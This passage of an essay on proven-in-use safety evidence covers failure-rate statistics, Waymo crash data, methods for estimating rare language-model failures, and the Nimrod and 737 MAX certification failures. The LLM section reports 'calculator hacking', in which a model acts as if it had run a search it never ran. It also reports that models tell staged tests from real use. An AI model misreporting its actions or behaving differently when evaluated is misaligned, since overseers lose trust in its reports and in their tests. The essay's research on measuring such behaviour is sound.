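Unreported failures weaken the claim proportionally. If users report only one failure in ten, 300 million hours with no logged failures show only that the rate is below one in 10 million hours, a limit ten times higher than the engineer thinks. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ricque (2013) wrote that he knew of no manufacturer in the industries behind IEC 61508 with a solid process for collecting data from users. He said most did not know where or how their equipment was installed, and customers usually threw away a failed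 circuit board unless it was attached to something expensive.

### Are hours the right unit?

Matthew Squair objected to the whole approach in the same exchange. If a program contains a fatal fault that its present environment never triggers, it will run there without failing for an hour or for a thousand years, so in his view the thousand years prove no more than the hour. He also asked whether 300 hours in one environment should count for as much as 100 hours in each of three.

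Butler and Finelli had already replied that random inputs trigger a program's faults at random, and Schäbe and Braband also rely on this reply. More hours of use then give a fault more chances to be triggered.

The reply holds for a fault whose trigger occurs occasionally, but fails if the present environment never produces the trigger, as in Squair's example. An engineer really wants to count the different situations the software has been exposed to, and hours are a rough substitute. A flight control program that reads its sensors 50 times a second receives 180,000 inputs an hour, nearly all of them almost identical to the one before. This also answers Squair's second question. If the software will be used in all three environments, 100 hours in each are better evidence than 300 hours in one, which are no evidence about the other two.

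### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that it had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total at the end of 2025 at 170.7 million, so more than a third of the 271 million miles were driven in 2026.

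The most detailed peer-reviewed results are in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. According to the summary in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections. These results are strong evidence about injuries but almost no evidence about deaths. At the death rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so equally deadly cars would have a 54 per cent chance of causing none.

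Later figures follow the same pattern. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over some 220 million miles to March 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American body, counted all crashes over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes are common enough for that distance to show which rate is lower.

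The institute's results also vary by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the cars' crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. Someone who had seen only the Phoenix results would have expected too large a reduction in San Francisco.

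Waymo's 271 million miles do not prove as much as the 275 million in the RAND calculation would, though the totals are close. The calculation requires miles driven without a death, by an unchanged car, on roads like those behind the human death rate. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally update their cars while they collect miles. Waymo also drives only on city roads it has already mapped, while the human death rate covers the whole country.

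### A billion requests a day

Suppose a language model answers a billion requests a day. Before release, the developer tests it on a million representative requests and sees no dangerous answers. By the formula, the rate of dangerous answers is below three in a million at 95 per cent confidence, which still allows up to 3,000 a day.

Public safety tests are much smaller than this. The largest of eight that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on all of them shows only that the harmful rate is below 0.14 per cent. On a well-known set of 313 prompts, a model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully has a 73 per cent chance of a perfect score. (These prompts are meant to provoke harmful answers, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary requests.)

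Once the model is in service, three days without a failure give 3 billion failure-free requests and show a failure rate below one in a billion. At a billion requests a day, that rate still allows one failure a day. Showing that the model fails less than once a year takes three failure-free years at any volume, because the extra requests that lengthen the record also create more chances to fail. Few models stay in service unchanged for that long. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, analyses four successive releases in the company's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

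Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for the failures. Some of this work relies on the variation in a language model's answers, since the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

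Making ten thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a copy that often gives harmful answers, collect those answers, and weight each one by the original's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. An answer that the copy is a thousand times more likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

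The copy is the weak point, because if it misbehaves in different ways from the original, it will rarely produce the original's failures. The few it does produce get such large weights that the estimate is useless. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a copy. It samples only from the original and keeps shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

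These methods estimate the risk of a known request. A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has sent yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely the model is to misbehave on each request in a test set, even if it never does. They take the ten riskiest requests and plot a transformed version of each risk against how rare a risk that high is in the test set. They then extend a straight line through the points to estimate the risk of the worst request in a much larger set. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of the misuse cases. Across the main misuse experiments, the forecast was too low about a third of the time.

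Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source and did not test what happens when the kind of request changes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why this matters. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about a hundred. If common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecast based on them can work. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

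The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kind, so it helps less when nobody has collected inputs of that kind.

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against real traffic. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those seen after release. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce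 the real service closely enough. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though it was usually more accurate where a rate had changed by half or more.

For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003 per cent. At a billion replies a day, a misbehaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 30,000 times a day. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The formula gives about a 90 per cent chance that the simulation would contain no such failure.

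### Failures that wait for a rare setting

A model can have a low failure rate because it rarely meets the situation that can make it fail, or because it rarely fails in that situation. If s is the share of requests that involve the situation and f is the chance of failure in each of those requests, a log of all requests shows only the product s × f.

Suppose the dangerous situation is a model working as an agent with unsupervised control of part of a power grid, and it arises ten times a year. After a year without a failure, the developer has a record of 365 billion requests, but only ten are relevant. From those ten, the developer can conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only that f is below about 26 per cent. Showing that f is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failure-free occasions, or 300 years. If ten times as many people ask the model for recipes, s falls, f stays the same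 and the developer learns nothing more about the grid.

The developer can stage the rare situation instead and run it 3,000 times in a few days, but models can often recognise a staged test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests and mistook only about 5 per cent of real conversations for tests. The conversations they replayed from past traffic looked much more like real use, but past traffic contains hardly any of the rare situations and none that depend on abilities the new model is the first to have.

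## How did thirty years of flying mislead the Nimrod safety case?

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, a few minutes after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Unlike the makers of a new technology, the people who worked on the safety case had a long service record to draw on, and most of them assumed that this record had already shown the aircraft was safe.

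The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the ministry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and says that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

### Hot air beside a fuel tank

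Enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot-air duct lit the fire. The duct carried engine air at around 400 degrees through a dry bay, a compartment beside the No. 7 fuel tank that should contain no fuel.

Three design decisions over twenty years created the hazard. Hawker Siddeley, the original manufacturer, fitted the "cross-feed" duct in about 1969. According to SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, it carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down in flight and restart them. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit that drew on the duct, which was then routinely hot in flight, not only during engine starts. In about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent in-flight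 refuelling equipment. If a tank overflowed during refuelling, fuel could escape through a blow-off valve just forward of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through the joints.

Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow of this kind, with a leaking pipe coupling in the bay the second most likely source. The earlier Board of Inquiry had rated the two as equally likely. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

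If the overflow theory is right, every part worked as its designers intended. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after the Review, judges in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. In that case, a log of component failures would have had nothing to record until the aircraft caught fire.

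### Who wrote it, who checked it and who signed

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's had begun. That work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the Review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry's group responsible for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

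BAE Systems had to identify and assess the hazards and show how each one was controlled. When it handed over its work in 2004, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30 per cent were "Unclassified", with no grade of risk. For many of these, its reports only vaguely recommended further work. At the handover meetings, its representatives gave the impression that the task was complete and, in Haddon-Cave's judgement, deliberately kept the scale of the gaps from their customer.

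Anyone who read the reports closely could still have found those gaps. But the project team gave the task to a fairly junior person without adequate supervision and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without a proper briefing, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

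The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself.

### Hazard H73

One of those hazards was H73, a fire caused by the hot duct. BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified, and the project team graded it "Tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that they graded it at a meeting in August 2004. Those present judged an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", and Baber accepted that the grade should have been higher, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Army Technology reported that he also called putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

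People can judge a possible catastrophe tolerable only if they believe it is very unlikely. Several statements in the safety case made this fire look unlikely, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual compares them with the real aircraft.

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay has fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while an engine starts | It ran routinely throughout the flight to supply the air conditioning |
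| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, could have corrected most of this. They had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

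The leak rate is the strangest entry, because the authors attributed it to in-service data. At one leak per million flying hours, a fleet with 30 leaks a year would have to fly 30 million hours a year, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. The gap is smaller if the figure applied to each coupling rather than each aircraft, though the Military Aviation Authority still calls it far too optimistic. The service record that made everyone confident also contained the evidence against H73's grade, but nobody seems to have compared the record with the grade.

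The Nimrod safety case omitted the overflow route. The RAF already knew from experience that fuel could come out of the blow-off valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further aft, but nobody considered the valve together with the hot duct behind it.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributes so much carelessness to a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew. A wrong entry about insulation would seem harmless to anyone who believed that, since they would think correcting it could not change the conclusion.

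The assumption had some basis, because the RAF would have found out early on if the duct had set fuel alight on one flight in a thousand. But nobody tested the flying record against the conditions that industrial standards set for a proven-in-use claim. The record would have failed on its length, the quality of the log, configuration and conditions of use.

By 2001, added equipment and age had changed the Nimrod since it entered service in 1969. A standard such as IEC 61508 would have required an analysis of how the air-conditioning unit and the refuelling equipment each affected everything around it. When work on the safety case began, the Nimrod had flown with permanent refuelling equipment for only about twelve years. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft tended to describe them as designed and ignore their deterioration.

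The RAF also used its Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept postponing their retirement because the replacement aircraft was late. Without those delays, XV230 would probably have stopped flying before September 2006.

A usable log has to separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, but people had come to treat fuel leaks as harmless. Haddon-Cave calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a fault because it hasn't yet led to anything terrible. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the ministry, adds that nobody monitored the trend in leaks or analysed the history of duct failures. In November 2004, a duct for the extra air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying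 this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case would not be finished for another four months, so there was time to reopen H73.

The RAF had already lost at least three other Nimrods: one after bird strikes, one in a stall, and one that its crew ditched after a fire they could not put out. None of these accidents had the same cause as the loss of XV230, but they make it harder to describe the thirty years as successful.

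By the formula for failure-free use, even thirty years without a fire of this kind anywhere in the fleet would have shown only, at 95 per cent confidence, that such fires happen less often than once in ten years. For the twelve years with permanent refuelling equipment, the limit is once in four years. Both figures assume that the aircraft and their work stayed the same, which they did not. To support a rate below one in a million flying hours, the RAF would have needed 3 million hours without such a fire, equivalent to more than eleven aircraft flying continuously for thirty years. One fire in nearly 37 years of service is consistent with the record that people had taken as proof of safety.

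### "Paper safety" and the risk case

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, had led to "paper safety", in which reassuring paperwork took the place of real improvements. Contractors padded their reports to justify the invoice and to add what he calls a "thud factor". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote the reports in back offices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Staff who might have used the finished documents often could not get at them. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to the Nimrod's safety case.

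Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to examine paperwork when they should have been checking what happened in practice.

The Nimrod safety case was also difficult to write because others had finished the design decades before. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised against trying to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written during development. For an old system, they recommended looking for hazards with inadequate controls, and arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. Kelly also warned of the "apologetic safety case", whose author explains why a design that doesn't quite work is acceptable, because a redesign would be too expensive or embarrassing.

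Haddon-Cave therefore proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that they were for managing risk, not assuming safety. The armed forces or their regulator would write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and would keep them short. He defined a risk case modestly, as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

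The ministry replied within seven weeks. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement of 16 December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name was among the four it refused. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* gives the ministry's reasons: people across defence and civil industry already understood the old term, a new one would cause confusion, and the ministry could achieve the same aim without it.

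The ministry agreed to use his definition for aviation, but the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses the older one from Defence Standard 00-56. The audit panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved in safety cases. It did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter.

H73 was already on a list of hazards with the wrong grade beside it, so a new name alone would not have saved XV230. The change of task behind the name might have done more. People who already believe an aircraft is safe, and have to show that it is, can easily treat an unclassified hazard as unfinished paperwork. They would find that harder if their task were to work out how the crew might die.

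The idea has some support outside defence. Sujan (2016) reviews practice in six British industries and argues that healthcare might best use safety cases to set out risks rather than to show a regulator that safety is acceptable. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation devotes an appendix of its guide for inspectors to the Review's list of shortcomings and traps.

### The argument over blame

Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for criticism: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had run defence logistics. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for the failings in its safety review and apologised.

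He also blamed the ministry's reforms. The Strategic Defence Review of 1998 began years of reorganisation, and the logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. Also in 1998, an RAF review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to maintain its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Notes of a meeting that September describe the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them.

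A critic writing on the website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* thinks Haddon-Cave put the responsibility in the wrong place. The critic traces the failures to a 1987 policy, eleven years before the reforms that Haddon-Cave blamed, and argues that Baber inherited no running safety case. If so, Baber's team was trying to reconstruct in four years a safety case that others should have kept up for decades, the exercise McDermid and Kelly advised against. An earlier origin would spread the blame more widely but would not explain why the team accepted a list on which two hazards in five were still open.

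## How did a new flight control function pass as part of a proven aircraft?

The Boeing 737 had a far stronger record than the Nimrod. Airlines had flown it since 1968, and Boeing had delivered more than 9,000 by August 2011, when it announced the 737 MAX, a version with new engines. The MAX entered service in May 2017. Two crashed within minutes of take-off, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings, and flight control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was new to the 737, so the older aircraft's record did not cover it.

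### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing dropped the idea in 2011 after American Airlines warned that it was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. An industry analyst estimated that fitting new engines to the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

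The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new, larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions the nose then tended to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. MCAS countered the pitch-up by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail that helps hold the nose up or down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, examined the design after the crashes. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the stabiliser only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser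 again.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also asked a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the FAA's work on MCAS. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have failed the rules on manoeuvring. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds because flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour close to a stall. Air presses less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect.

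Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, said MCAS had changed from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". On the accident flights, its first activation lasted nine or ten seconds. At its rate of 0.27 degrees per second, that is a movement of about 2.5 degrees.

### A hazard for the pilots to handle

Aircraft manufacturers grade each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how much they must do to prevent it. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's work, and should happen only rarely.

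Boeing gave an MCAS failure outside the normal range of flight conditions the worse grade of "hazardous", for which the probability must be no more than one in 10 million. It met that limit by multiplying the chance of an MCAS failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions at the time, so the system itself only needed a failure probability of one in 10,000. JATR objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights, and that manufacturers do not normally use it in this kind of calculation.

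The "major" grade depended on the pilots' response. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise an unwanted movement, that countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately re-trim the aircraft (move the stabiliser back), and that they would follow memorised procedures. These assumptions, which Boeing made for all its models, were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

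Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. It did not simulate the causes of an unwanted activation, so the moving stabiliser was the only problem and the pilots did not have to work out which problem to deal with first. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and brought up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

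FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. In those four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. JATR found no studies to support the one-second and three-second figures. The three-second figure dates from at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and was meant for test pilots who know which fault is coming. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

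In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House Committee that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he had not known of the test until 2020, but had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. Boeing had graded unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard because it expected pilots to intervene in time. One slow response cannot show how often pilots would fail to do so, but it was a good reason to test more of them.

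### One sensor, many activations

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. A Boeing engineer questioned this in December 2015. JATR found that the design did not compare the two sensors' readings and did not limit MCAS's authority enough to keep the effects of a failure within the grade Boeing had given that failure.

Boeing's analysis of sensor failures across the whole aircraft covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing classed that combination as catastrophic but accepted the risk because the combination was extremely improbable. It did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, because the combination was already classed as catastrophic. It also did not analyse a false reading from a single sensor, on the grounds that the worst case covered it.

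Boeing could accept the double failure because it was so rare. But these two decisions did not cover a single failure, which is much more likely and which MCAS had also made dangerous.

Boeing's written failure analysis covered a version of MCAS that worked only at high speed. When Boeing extended the software to low speeds, it considered a new analysis unnecessary because it regarded high speed as the critical case. JATR found no documented safety analysis of any later version. The NTSB reports that pilots did re-evaluate the hazard in a moving simulator after the 2016 change, and that Boeing kept the same hazard grade. But the hazard table in the certified aircraft's paperwork still gave the old limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, as Boeing acknowledged to the FAA in December 2018.

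Boeing considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. It assumed the crew would fully re-trim the aircraft after each activation, so the next would start from the same position as the first. If the crew instead reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees that each activation adds, five activations leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees out of position, and a sixth brings that to 5 degrees. Boeing staff had discussed the danger of repeated activation in 2016.

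### How the 737's record covered MCAS

Under US law, a new aircraft design must meet the latest safety regulations, but the "changed product rule" lets a manufacturer certify a modified version of an approved aircraft partly under older ones. An older regulation can still apply if the change is not significant or does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the new regulation would add little safety or be impractical. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and its certification combined regulations from that year with later ones.

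This rule has a reasonable basis. Engineers know a great deal about a part that has flown for decades, and a redesign would throw that knowledge away. Changes to the cockpit can also confuse pilots who fly both versions. JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule for the MAX, and that it worked well for separate changes but badly for their combined effect. Boeing's list for the FAA had 201 significant changes and mentioned MCAS only briefly, as a software modification.

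The rule covers changed parts and whatever those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged from the previous generation of 737, the Next Generation (NG), and MCAS did not affect them. But their false readings could affect MCAS. JATR recommended that the process also cover unchanged parts that can affect a change. A proper change analysis for a proven-in-use claim should have caught the sensors' effect on MCAS, because the old sensors had a new use.

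Boeing reused parts of the NG's safety analysis, including its assumptions about how crews respond to a false sensor reading, although such a reading could not set off MCAS on the NG. The FAA also exempted the MAX from parts of the modern rules on cockpit alerts. Boeing had argued that the MAX was similar to the NG and that differences between them might confuse pilots. It assumed those pilots would have NG experience, but some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

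Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. JATR thought the two versions differed so much in function and implementation that Boeing should have presented MCAS to the FAA as novel. The tanker's version worked only at high speed, so even a perfect record would have provided no evidence about the low-speed function.

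FAA staff asked whether the changes as a whole might require more pilot training. Boeing replied that no earlier project of this kind had needed such an assessment and that the guidance did not require one. The FAA accepted this in January 2016, about two months before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

### What the regulator did not know

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work to manufacturers, which gives the authorities access to more experts than they could employ directly. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

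The FAA initially delegated approval of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. At first it kept approval of the safety documents for MCAS, but it later delegated that too. According to JATR, delegation on this scale does not make an aircraft unsafe, provided the regulator knows enough to check the work. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA.

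Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread its description over several documents, many of them revisions of NG paperwork. None of this material included which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser, and several documents omitted the extension to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

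JATR thought that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded a separate analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations did not anticipate. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The FAA can also write special conditions for features that its rules do not cover.

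The FAA staff who decided on pilot training knew even less. The House Committee describes sparing airlines the cost of simulator training as one of Boeing's main principles for the programme. In early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual. The head of the FAA's training board later reminded Boeing that it had presented MCAS as operating "way" outside normal flight. Pilots began flying the MAX without knowing it had MCAS.

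### Two crashes and the months between

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening. The crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser on his advice and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches.

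The next flight, Lion Air 610, took off from Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time with the trim switches, but their last few corrections were incomplete. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. It did not mention MCAS by name.

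In an analysis dated 3 December, FAA staff estimated the risk that remained with the directive in force. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted activation. They predicted that unless Boeing corrected MCAS, more than 15 fatal crashes would kill over 2,900 people over the life of the fleet, which would eventually have 4,800 aircraft and fly for about thirty years.

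The FAA expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying until then, a decision its own estimate makes easier to understand. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full thirty years, the estimated 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, the 387 in service by March 2019 would have had about a one in 40 chance of a crash between the analysis and the end of July.

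That result depends on the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail. Two crews had already faced MCAS with a false sensor reading. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. If the analysts had assumed that half of all crews would fail, the same calculation would have predicted more than one crash before the end of July. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the directive should have improved the odds, but the FAA already had reason to doubt that a new instruction would be enough. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA had ordered pilots to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major US airline's 737 when the warning sounded, and the crew left their masks off.

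Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision by saying pilots "are part of the system". He told the House investigators that he did not know the details of the estimate, and the FAA would not tell them which senior officials did. At the end of January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots need only read about MCAS, arguing that the system did not affect flight safety. In February, the FAA described the Lion Air crash to congressional leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

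Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect electrical power from the stabiliser trim, and apparently used them. The stabiliser was still out of position, and they could now move it only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser is out of position. (The wheel in the Boeing engineering simulator that JATR tried did not reproduce these forces.) About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed two brief movements of the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

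### Pilots, maintenance and design

The investigators agree that MCAS played a central part in both crashes. They disagree about how much to say about everyone else.

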